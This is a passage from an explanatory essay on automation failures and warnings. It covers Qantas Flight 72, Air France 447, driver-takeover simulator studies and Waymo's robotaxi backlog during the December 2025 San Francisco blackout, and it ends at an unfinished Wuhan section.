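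Northrop Grumman's engineers had also analysed how the unit could fail, listing the ways each component could break and working out the effect on the unit's output. They considered only hardware failures, one at a time. The analysis included a category called "indeterminate output", which could be stretched to cover the spikes, but it never discussed an output that was right most of the time and repeatedly wrong for an instant. Airbus used this analysis in its own assessment of the flight controls, which therefore had the same omission. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists this omission among the ATSB's formal findings.

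It would be unfair to expect ordinary testing to have found the fault, since the ATSB knew of only three occurrences in more than 128 million hours of operation. Two were in the same unit, which suggests that a few units were unusually susceptible. The investigators never identified the trigger. They thought most candidates were unlikely, but had too little evidence to judge whether a high-energy atmospheric particle had struck a chip.

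The fault first occurred in September 2006, in the same unit on the same aircraft. Technicians tested the unit on the ground, found no fault and returned the aircraft to service, as the manufacturer's procedures allowed. Switching the unit off and on again cleared the fault, so later tests could not detect it. The fault also interfered with the storage of fault messages, so after the 2008 accident the unit's memory contained none from the flight.

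The same model had another failure, known as *dozing*, in which it stopped sending data. Northrop Grumman found about 100 cases a year in 2008 and 2009, and the true number was probably much higher. Dozing left the aircraft with two sources of data instead of three, and didn't affect the autopilot or the flight controls. This is a very good comparison between going silent and sending wrong data, since the units and the aircraft were the same. It favours silence, provided the other units keep working. Ariane 5 had no working unit left, because the same number caused both to shut down.

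### Twenty-two messages about one fault

In the two minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the first dive, the pilots heard at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings. A stall warning calls for more speed and an overspeed warning for less. The captain noticed that his airspeed and altitude readings were fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he flew by those instead. He was right, but the warnings had given him little help in working this out.

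By the end of the flight the pilots had also received 22 different written messages. They were of very different quality:

| What the message reported | What was actually wrong |
|---|---|
| The inertial part of unit 1 had failed | This was true, but the dangerous data came from the air data part |
| The ground-proximity warning and automatic braking were unavailable | They had lost data they needed from unit 1 |
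| Sensor heaters and satellite-navigation receivers had failed | Nothing: unit 1 was sending false fault reports about them |
| Flight control computer 3 had failed | Its hardware was healthy, but its two channels had disagreed about the spikes |

The last of these was a side effect of a good design, in which each flight control computer has two channels that do the same calculation and compare results. The channels read the incoming data at slightly different times, so during a dive they were using different angles of attack. The computer treated the disagreement as an internal fault.

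The display could show seven lines and put the newest message first among those of equal priority. The messages came and went with the spikes, and reappeared faster than the pilots could deal with them. The pilots couldn't silence the sounds, which they described as a significant distraction.

Nothing before the first dive indicated a problem with the flight controls. The fault message for the air data part of unit 1 would have been the most useful one, but it didn't appear until 13:13, half an hour after the dive. Unit 3 had generated the message, and the matching warning light on the overhead panel stayed off because only unit 1 could switch it on.

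Yet much earlier, at 12:40, several of the aircraft's systems had recorded in the maintenance log that there was a problem with unit 1's data. The pilots saw only a list of the problems this caused. Maintenance staff in Sydney, who could read the fault messages remotely, told the crew at 13:10 that unit 1 seemed to be the common factor, but they had no action to recommend. Later they suggested switching off flight control computer 3. The crew did so, but the warnings continued.

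The pilots needed only to be told to switch off the air data part of unit 1, not given a full diagnosis. They could have done that with one button. The instruction that appeared with the inertial fault was to take the captain's attitude and heading from unit 3. They followed it after the first dive, but it did not stop the spikes from reaching the flight control computers.

### What changed after Flight 72

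Airbus soon issued a procedure for switching off a unit that behaved this way. On 27 December 2008, a different unit on another Qantas A330 developed the same fault. Following the procedure, the crew switched off the unit's air data part 28 seconds after the fault began, and the aircraft didn't dive. This is weak evidence that the procedure prevents dives, since in 2006 the crew had left the faulty unit on for 30 minutes without a dive either. The procedure also failed to shut down the inertial part, so Airbus revised the procedure.

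According to the ATSB, Airbus then redesigned the algorithm that processes angle of attack, and Northrop Grumman modified the built-in test to better detect errors in transmitted data. The new algorithm is probably the more valuable change, because it protects the aircraft from spikes whatever their cause, whereas nobody could design a test for the cause without knowing what it was. The ATSB also wanted more research into how engineers and safety analysts evaluate complex designs, because peer review, safety assessment, simulation and flight testing had all missed the gap in the filter.

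### Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report three years later. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the first cause it gave, a "temporary inconsistency between the measured airspeeds". Ice crystals had probably blocked the *pitot probes*, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air.

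When the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to *alternate law*, a mode without the usual automatic protection against stalling. That protection was one of the two that had wrongly pushed the nose of Flight 72 down. Withdrawing it when the data are doubtful is reasonable, but it leaves the pilots to prevent a stall just after they have lost some of their instruments.

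The captain was out of the cockpit and two copilots were at the controls. The copilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the standby airspeed for just under a minute. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then stalled and fell.

The automatic changes showed the pilots that the autopilot was off and that they had lost some protections, but not why. The pilots had to connect the changes with the airspeed readings themselves. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that they recognised the loss of reliable airspeed but didn't carry out the checklist for it. BEA's *Final Report* (2012), a presentation of the findings, lists the failure to connect the loss with the checklist as a separate step in the accident, after the blocked probes and the control inputs that upset the flight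 path.

The design of the message system may help explain it. Most faults on an A330 bring up a message with the required actions underneath. According to the ATSB, unreliable airspeed was one of the few situations that had no such message in Qantas's manual, which was based on Airbus's, and pilots had to remember the procedure. The Qantas pilots had far too many messages to read and did not see the instruction they needed, while the Air France pilots had noticed the right problem but had to recall the response without an instruction to follow.

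### The warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket noise, had already sounded briefly before the aircraft reached its highest point. It then sounded again for 54 seconds. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned it and had no angle-of-attack display to check it against. The Flight Safety Foundation says they either thought the warning was false or mistook the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign that it was flying too fast.

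Then the warning stopped, although the stall had become worse. This happened in four steps:

1. The aircraft was falling with its nose up, so the air struck the pitot probes at a steep angle and they measured much less than the true speed.
2. Once the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the aircraft's systems treated the angle of attack as invalid.
3. In alternate law the warning depends on the highest *valid* angle of attack. There was no longer a valid angle, so there was nothing to trigger the warning.
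4. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots and the angle of attack became valid again. It was still far too high, so the warning came back.

The 60-knot rule makes sense on the ground. The sensor is a small vane that lines up with the airflow, and in slow air it can point anywhere. An A330 can't normally fly anywhere near 60 knots, so a speed that low should mean it is on a runway or taxiway. Without the rule, pilots might hear false stall warnings while taxiing. The designers evidently didn't expect an aircraft to be so deeply stalled that its airspeed readings would fall below 60 knots in flight.

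Under the rule, the warning came back when the pilots lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, and could stop when they raised it. Anyone who used the sound to judge whether the last control movement had helped would have drawn the wrong conclusion each time.

The loss of the stall warning may have misled the captain most. He returned to the cockpit about 50 seconds after the continuous warning began, and it stopped within seconds. He then had less than three minutes to work out what was happening in an aircraft that was falling with no stall warning.

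Still, the rule can't explain why the aircraft stalled, because the warning had worked for 54 seconds by then without any effective response. The BEA didn't include the rule among the direct causes. It put more weight on the lost airspeeds, the control inputs, the forgotten procedure, and the crew's failure to recognise first the approach to the stall and then the stall itself. Brisson (2012), in *'Faulty data misled pilot' in 2009 Atlantic Air France crash*, quotes the chief investigator as saying that the two pilots at the controls never understood that they were in a stall. The most one can say with confidence is that the silence removed a clue when they badly needed one. Whether they would have acted on it is doubtful, given how they had responded so far. (The experiments in the next section measure how people respond to alarms under more controlled conditions.)

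### One silence for two different states

The stall warning had only two outputs, but there were three possible states:

| State | Output |
|---|---|
| The angle of attack is valid and below the threshold | Silence |
| The angle of attack is valid and above the threshold | Warning |
| The angle of attack is invalid, so the system can't tell | Silence |

The aircraft's computers distinguished the third state from the first. The distinction was lost only at the last step, when the system converted the data into a sound.

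On most flights this hardly matters, because the third state occurs only on the ground. On Flight 447, however, the deep stall caused the low airspeed readings that disabled the warning, so the lack of a warning was not evidence that the aircraft was safe.

The simplest way to give the third state its own output is to display a message that the stall warning is unavailable. The message would be accurate, but it would add a line to the display during an emergency, and Flight 72 shows how little a crew can do with another line. Pilots who already doubted that they were stalling might also take the message as confirmation that the warning had been faulty all along.

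Another option is to keep the warning going once it has started, until a valid angle of attack shows that the stall is over. The warning would then have continued throughout Flight 447's fall, including when the pilot lowered the nose. This approach also wouldn't cause false alarms during taxiing, since no warning would have been sounding when the aircraft slowed after landing. But a false warning could get stuck if the data became invalid while it was sounding, so pilots would need a way to cancel it.

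The third possibility is to apply the 60-knot rule only when another source, such as a landing-gear sensor, confirms that the aircraft is on the ground. The vane would then remain in use during a deep stall, when the air is still moving fast enough to turn it. This directly addresses the mistaken assumption, but it makes the warning depend on another sensor that can fail.

### What changed after Flight 447

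The BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects ranging from pilot training to search and rescue. According to Flying magazine, they included better training for airline crews, better information on the flight instruments and a review of how the stall warning works at very low airspeeds. The BEA also asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. This would have let the pilots of Flight 447 check the warning, but if the display had gone blank below 60 knots, it would have been unavailable at the same speeds as the warning.

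AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France had already recognised deficiencies in the probes, and that work to fit new ones began on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European Aviation Safety Agency had studied earlier cases of icing and decided not to make the change compulsory, but it reversed that decision later that year. Better probes make a crew less likely to lose its airspeed readings to ice, but they don't affect the 60-knot rule. In a deep stall, even a clean probe can give too low a speed because the air isn't coming from straight ahead.

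## Experiments on people whose automation fails

The pilots of Flight 447 never mentioned a stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds. Nobody can rerun the flight with a different warning to see whether they would have responded. Researchers can approximate this in a simulator by giving a message to one group and withholding it from another. Many of these experiments put people in charge of an automated car that is about to fail.

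### Why people monitor automation poorly

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes how engineers replace human operators in industrial plants because they consider people unreliable, yet expect the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Studies going back to 1950 found that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm with a sound therefore has to monitor the display, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system stops working. At FirstEnergy, the operators took almost an hour and a half to notice that theirs had. Making operators keep a log of the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

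Taking over is also difficult because the operator needs to know what the process is doing and what it will do next. People who control a process by hand build up this picture as they work, and might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. An operator who has to take over from a computer within seconds has no time to do this, and may also be out of practice. The operator is likely to need more skill than usual, since something has probably gone wrong with the process.

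Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects until it can't correct any further. Bainbridge concludes that "automatic systems should fail obviously" and should check for unusual changes in whatever they control. She advises against designing computers to degrade gracefully, because gradual decline is hard to notice. Fail-operational systems can be compatible with this advice, since a system can keep working after a fault and still announce that it has lost its backup.

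### An autopilot that hid a failing engine

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 gradually lost power in its outer right engine. The uneven thrust would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot corrected for this until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged.

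Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, uses this accident to argue that the trouble with automation is missing feedback. He imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked that he had to correct the aircraft more and more, and wondered why. That status report, even without a diagnosis, would have prompted the captain to look for the cause while there was still time.

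A second case shows how little the report needs to contain. In 1987 a flight engineer on a three-engine airliner noticed that the fuel in tank 3 was falling, although he was feeding all the engines from tank 2. He didn't know why, but he told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel pouring out of the wing had left the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been correcting for it.

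In both cases the pilots could have seen the problem earlier, because the autopilot moved the same controls that they used. But the slowly turning wheel was too easy to miss. Norman took part in a repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again failed to notice the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. This was a single informal trial, but it suggests that putting information in front of people isn't enough unless something draws their attention to it.

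Crew members don't always supply the missing feedback either. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod because its captain had become incapacitated during the approach, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer. But this captain hardly ever answered, so his silence didn't indicate that anything was wrong, much as FirstEnergy's operators learned nothing from a silent alarm system. United Airlines had tested this situation in a simulator by having captains pretend to be subtly incapacitated. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

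Norman thinks designers leave out feedback because the automation works well without it. He says it would be easy to write a program that reports when an autopilot is correcting more than usual, but it would cover only that problem. A general solution needs a machine that can work out what its own control settings imply, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build one. He also admits that nobody knew how to present such feedback without annoying people. His evidence is a handful of accidents and a thought experiment, which make his explanation plausible but don't show how much difference better feedback would make.

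### Silent steering failures

Mole and colleagues measured how quickly people respond when an automated car stops steering correctly and gives no warning. They tested 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, and left one out of the analysis for repeatedly moving the wheel while the automation was driving. Each participant supervised 192 short drives around a bend, on an empty road 3 metres wide, at about 18 miles per hour. Between 5 and 9 seconds into each drive, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little. The participants then had to pull a paddle behind the steering wheel and steer by hand to keep the car on the road.

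The severity of a failure was the time the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. In the worst case, when the car simply went straight on, this was 2.2 seconds. Mole and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results, which gives these averages for the four failures they repeated most often:

| Time until the car would leave the road | Time the driver took to respond | Time left when the driver took over |
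|---|---|---|
| 2.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 4.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 7.1 seconds | 4.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 9.6 seconds | 5.8 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

For each extra second they had to respond, drivers took about two-thirds of a second longer and kept the remaining third as a safety margin. This may be because people react to accumulated error, so a small, long deviation would have the same effect as a large, brief one.

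The car left the road in 9 drives, or 0.25% of the total, each time after the driver had taken over. There was no other traffic, so the experiment measured departures from the road, not collisions.

In half of the drives, participants also had to press a button whenever they heard certain letters. This slowed their responses to the four repeated failures by about 0.2 seconds on average. They also turned the wheel about 12% less than drivers without the extra task who took over at an equally urgent moment. These small effects matter when little time is available. For a failure that would take the car off the road in 2 seconds, the fitted model predicts that drivers would leave the road 1.3% of the time without the extra task and 4.4% with it.

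The participants also knew that something would go wrong in every drive. Earlier research on announced takeovers found that drivers who weren't expecting one responded about a second later than those who had already experienced one. If a car on a typical motorway bend stops turning and goes straight on, the driver has 2.7 seconds to respond. According to the fitted line, the average driver would take over with 1.3 seconds left. Another second of delay would reduce that to 0.3 seconds, less than the half-second that Mole and colleagues assume a driver needs to stay on the road. They calculate that with this delay, more than 75% of such failures would end with the car leaving its lane.

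About 61% of the variation in the predicted responses came from differences between drives by the same person, and only 35% from differences between people, though the sample was too small to make these percentages precise. Choosing or training better drivers is therefore unlikely to solve this problem, because even a driver who is usually quick will sometimes be slow.

Slow drift may be more dangerous than the table implies. In a thesis on how drivers recognise automation errors, Spiessl singles out a car slowly drifting out of its lane as especially hard to notice. Mole's participants had no reason to look away from the road. Spiessl also studied drivers who had other tasks, and the tasks that required active engagement interfered the most.

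### What a warning adds

If a car detects that it is reaching its limits, it can issue a *takeover request*, usually a sound and a visual signal for the driver to take control. Mole and colleagues didn't include a condition with a takeover request, so the effect of a warning can only be estimated from a rough comparison between experiments.

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues) tested drivers who were searching for a target on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway at 70 miles per hour. The car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle. Drivers who got only this request first touched the controls after 2.4 seconds on average, with about 4.6 seconds left before the collision. In the Leeds experiment, drivers had 7.1 seconds available, took 4.2 seconds to respond and had 2.9 left, although they had been watching the road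 the whole time.

The comparison favours the warning, but the two experiments used different speeds, hazards and measures of response. A warning doesn't always make people respond faster. The Leeds drivers took only 1.1 seconds to react to the worst silent failure, because a car heading straight for the edge of the road is itself an obvious alarm. A warning helps more when the failure is hard to see or the driver is looking elsewhere.

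*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) also allows drivers 7 seconds of warning in a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour. To give that warning, the car must recognise the hazard when it is still nearly 200 metres away.

### Showing drivers how uncertain the car is

An automated car may detect signs that it could fail before it can determine that it will. Fog, for example, scatters the pulses from its laser sensors and makes their readings less reliable. Several experiments have tested whether showing this uncertainty to the driver helps.

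Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a drawing of a face that looked uncertain when the situation was unclear. Compared with drivers without the symbol, those who saw it had more time left before a collision when the automation failed, knew more about the situation and the system's limits, and trusted the automation more. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed the uncertainty as seven bars. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, but still took over faster than drivers without them.

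Kunze and colleagues used a simulated heartbeat next to the speedometer. It beat 50 times a minute in clear weather and up to 140 times in thick fog, and the display flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up. All 34 participants received the takeover request, but only one group had the heartbeat, so the experiment measured what the display added to a warning:

| Average result | Without the display | With the display |
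|---|---|---|
| Time from the request to the driver's first action | 2.36 seconds | 2.09 seconds |
| Smallest time to collision during the takeover | 1.64 seconds | 2.77 seconds |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |

The first difference could easily be due to chance, but the other two were statistically significant. The display seems to have improved what the drivers did after the request more than how quickly they responded. To avoid the stopped vehicle safely, a driver also had to know that another car was passing on the right. Earlier in the drive, the researchers froze the simulation and asked the drivers about their surroundings, and the group with the display answered more questions correctly. A driver who already knows what is nearby can choose a manoeuvre sooner and carry it out less abruptly.

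The display also changed where people looked. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request, drivers with the display spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the preceding 40 seconds of clear weather. Drivers without it were in the same fog but didn't significantly change where they looked. The heartbeat gave drivers no information about the weather that they couldn't get by looking through the windscreen. As with the control wheel in Norman's fuel leak, they needed something to draw their attention to what was already visible.

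Beller's uncertain face raised drivers' trust, while Kunze's heartbeat lowered it in fog and didn't raise it in clear weather. Kunze's result may be more useful for safety, because drivers' trust varied with what the car could do. Without the heartbeat, drivers trusted the car about as much in thick fog as on a clear road.

### When more information does harm

Kunze's display also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it reported more effort and completed fewer of their search tasks, even in clear weather. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display, and they particularly disliked having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who monitored such displays for a long time began to miss changes, as Bainbridge would predict.

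Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when a computer helped the operator. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer's answers added to their workload. Advice saves work only if the person can rely on it without repeating the analysis, which is often unsafe when the advice is imperfect.

Alarms have a similar problem. Repeated false alarms cause the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond to later alarms more slowly or ignore them. This is somewhat reasonable, since most alarms about a rare fault may be false, as calculated earlier. Norman blames the practice of giving each instrument its own threshold and buzzer, with nothing to check whether the readings make sense together. The Qantas crew's 22 caution chimes in two minutes are an extreme example. Bainbridge rejects the idea of making the automation fail more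 often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

An uncertainty display could lose its effect in the same way. If the displayed heartbeat speeds up in every patch of fog and the car keeps driving safely each time, drivers may learn to ignore it. The main drive in Kunze's study lasted only 20 minutes, too short to show whether this happens.

The danger is more serious when the car is wrong without being uncertain. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, the heartbeat may stay slow because the software has detected no problem. Helldin's drivers looked away from the road for longer when they had the uncertainty bars, which is fine if a low reading means that the car is safe. If a low reading sometimes means that the car has missed something, the display encourages drivers to look away at the wrong moment. The fog experiments couldn't reveal this problem because their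 display was always right about the conditions.

The windscreen displays described earlier don't depend on the car estimating its own reliability. In a simulator experiment with 48 drivers, Wang and colleagues found evidence that such displays improve responses to silent failures by making drivers more aware of the situation. Spiessl built a similar display of the car's predicted path to help with slow drift. But these displays work only for drivers who are looking ahead, so they offer little help to someone searching for a target on a tablet.

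Feedback that people can feel avoids this limitation. Spiessl found that feedback through the steering wheel helped drivers recognise automation errors. Kunze and colleagues likewise suggest displays that drivers can see out of the corner of their eye. Both are closer than a number on the dashboard to the continual, unobtrusive feedback that Norman wanted.

The best message therefore depends on how much time is left and what the car can detect. While the automation can still handle the situation, a simple sign of how much difficulty it is having gives people time to look around and prepare. Once it has to hand over, drivers need an unmistakable request, and a longer explanation would probably distract them from the road. If the car hasn't detected its own error, it can still show what it has detected. None of these driving experiments tested a full diagnosis, which would be of little use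 to a driver with a few seconds to act, but FirstEnergy's operators had more than an hour and could have used one.

### From the simulator to the road

A driving simulator lets researchers repeat an emergency exactly without endangering anyone, but it leaves out some cues a real driver would have. The Leeds simulator didn't move and had no vehicle sounds, so participants couldn't feel the car start to drift, which may have made them slower to react than they would be on a real road. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites studies in which simulators that do move gave results comparable to real vehicles, for example on how the vehicle behaved and whether people felt sick, but neither of these measures how well people notice a failure. People in simulators may also underestimate their speed.

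The larger difference is probably that participants expect trouble. Mole's participants saw the automation fail in every drive, nearly 200 times in about an hour. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation steers towards a motorcycle without warning in every automated trial. The motorcycle's position varies so that participants can't learn where the danger will come from, but after a few trials they can probably guess that it is coming. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, each participant takes over nine times, and each request comes only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation starts driving.

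Kunze and colleagues used a single failure to make their experiment more realistic. But their participants had just practised for 30 to 40 minutes, including several emergency manoeuvres, and the researchers had told them that the automation could fail. The drive itself lasted less than half an hour, which is the limit Bainbridge gives for sustained visual attention.

People who own automated cars may drive them for months without a failure. In a later essay on these cars, Norman argues that automation is most dangerous when it does almost everything, because the people supervising it learn complacency over hundreds or thousands of hours. This emphasis differs from that of his original paper, since better feedback may not help a driver who has stopped paying attention to it. If a car hardly ever fails, looking elsewhere most of the time is a reasonable way to divide one's attention, so this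 complacency is not simply carelessness. Even a driver whose trust is perfectly calibrated will miss some failures.

The response times from these experiments are therefore probably too optimistic for real roads, as Mole and colleagues say of their own predictions. Comparisons between two groups in the same simulator are more trustworthy, because the missing motion and the expectation of failure affect both groups. But these comparisons show only that a display helps people who have used it for less than an hour. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep making the effort to check the display used in their study if the car continued to drive safely.

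## Robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

A driverless taxi has no driver to warn or to take over. If it is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote worker for help, and if it can't continue, it is supposed to stop somewhere safe. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led so many of Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis to ask for help that the company's staff fell behind. On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan.

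### How a robotaxi asks for help

Waymo's remote staff don't steer the cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car's software sends them a specific question and can use or reject the answer. The signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. Staff don't watch any car continuously, so they rely on its software to send a request. In rare cases, some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of its lane at 2 miles per hour, but Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that this has happened only in training.

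Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests a *confirmation check* and waits for a person to agree that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks early on, out of caution.

A confirmation check provides a second opinion from outside the car's software, but that opinion can be wrong too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge how much the cars depend on this help or how often it prevents a mistake.

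### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The main events were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities are losing power |
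| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed their usual number |
| 17:28 | City staff call Waymo about a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a car that is blocking a fire engine |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |
| 20:24 | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

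Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car was recorded as needing outside help to proceed. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure is the number of stops, and one car could stop several times.

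After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the other cars by hand, which fits the 63 retrievals SFCTA reports. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says these 63 cars were stopped in intersections, but Waymo's total includes cars parked out of the way.

Waymo reasonably argues that the 1,593 stops don't measure its effect on traffic, because some came from congestion or other drivers' behaviour. The total also leaves out how long each stop lasted and where the car was, which would matter more to an ambulance driver than the number of stops. Waymo at first declined to give the total. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative cited concerns about trade secrets.

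### How separate requests became a backlog

Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of confirmation requests. It hasn't published the number of requests, so the rates in this example are invented. The example does use a real staffing figure from February 2026, when Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 cars. The number on the night of the blackout may have been different.

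Suppose all 70 are free to help and each request takes 30 seconds. Together they can clear 140 requests a minute. On a normal evening, with 100 requests a minute, cars hardly wait at all. If a blackout raises this to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute:

| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
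| 20 minutes | 1,200 | 8.6 minutes |

If the surge ends after 20 minutes and requests fall back to 100 a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute and need another half-hour to clear it. The surge therefore causes 50 minutes of delays, even though the staff work at the same speed throughout.

The actual backlog was almost certainly shorter than 1,200, since only 829 cars were in the area and a waiting car presumably doesn't send a second request. Even if all 829 had sent requests at once, 70 people taking 30 seconds per request would have answered them in about six minutes. Yet one car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Either many requests took far longer than 30 seconds, or fewer staff were available, or something besides the queue caused the longest delays.

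In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that robotaxis were blocking one another. If car A can't move until car B does, answering A first achieves nothing, so staff need to know which car to release first. He also suspects that companies have poor systems for ranking and assigning requests. He labels these ideas speculation, but they would explain why some cars waited much longer than they would have in a simple queue.

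Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports his view, because nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service, and each new trip in the area could add to the surge.

Each car had detected its own uncertainty and reported it, but someone receiving hundreds of separate requests won't necessarily realize they have one cause. The Qantas pilots had a similar problem with 22 messages about one faulty unit. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there ask for confirmation less often.

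In the example, halving the requests to 100 a minute would prevent the backlog, while Waymo would need 30 more people on duty to keep up with 200 a minute. But fewer requests also mean that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether the cars can do without those checks depends on how often a person would have overruled them. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show how often, because the total includes any that a person had approved.

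### The part played by lost mobile coverage

Accounts differ on whether the cars could reach the staff. CBS News reports that the local 5G network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. In its accounts, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost coverage.

A complete loss of coverage doesn't fit Waymo's account, because requests that never arrived couldn't have formed a backlog. Patchy coverage could fit both accounts, since some cars would have been waiting for busy staff and others for an answer that could not reach them. A car can't easily tell these two situations apart, for the same reason that a receiver can't tell a slow computer from a crashed one.

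The distinction affects the remedy, since extra staff can't help a car with no connection. That car needs to stop waiting after a set time and park by itself. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to do this, typically by pulling off to the side of the road.

William Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without mobile service, and he blamed regulators for requiring a 5G connection. His argument is stronger against the confirmation checks than against the connection requirement, because a car that must have a connection while carrying passengers can still park itself when the connection fails.

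### Why the city could not reach Waymo

The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of which the dispatchers spent on hold.

During one of these calls, firefighters were heading to a fire near Grant Avenue. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., the city had sent automatic messages asking robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire engines. A dispatcher called at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

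The mayor's texts worked little better at first. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a republished San Francisco Chronicle article, reports that Waymo's co-chief executive answered his first messages with a thumbs-up. At 8:24 p.m. she told him that her teams had cleared the locations before 7 and had said they would inform him. Waymo had therefore known for more than an hour that the locations were clear, which the mayor needed to know and hadn't been told.

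The city identified 42 incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved robotaxis that blocked public transport, and one of these delayed a vehicle for 41 minutes. The city believes it missed many others because its staff were too busy to record them. Waymo knew of two instances in which emergency workers had to move the cars themselves, while the city documented at least four.

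Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed its answers on the hotline. The hotline was therefore slowest when the city most needed it. Separate hotline staff would have made response times less dependent on the number of requests from cars.

There had been an earlier warning in June 2025. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times over about four hours without an effective response, and the mayor had to send a text then too. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, disputed that the December blackout was unusual, telling Axios that California loses power all the time (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

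### The Wuhan outage

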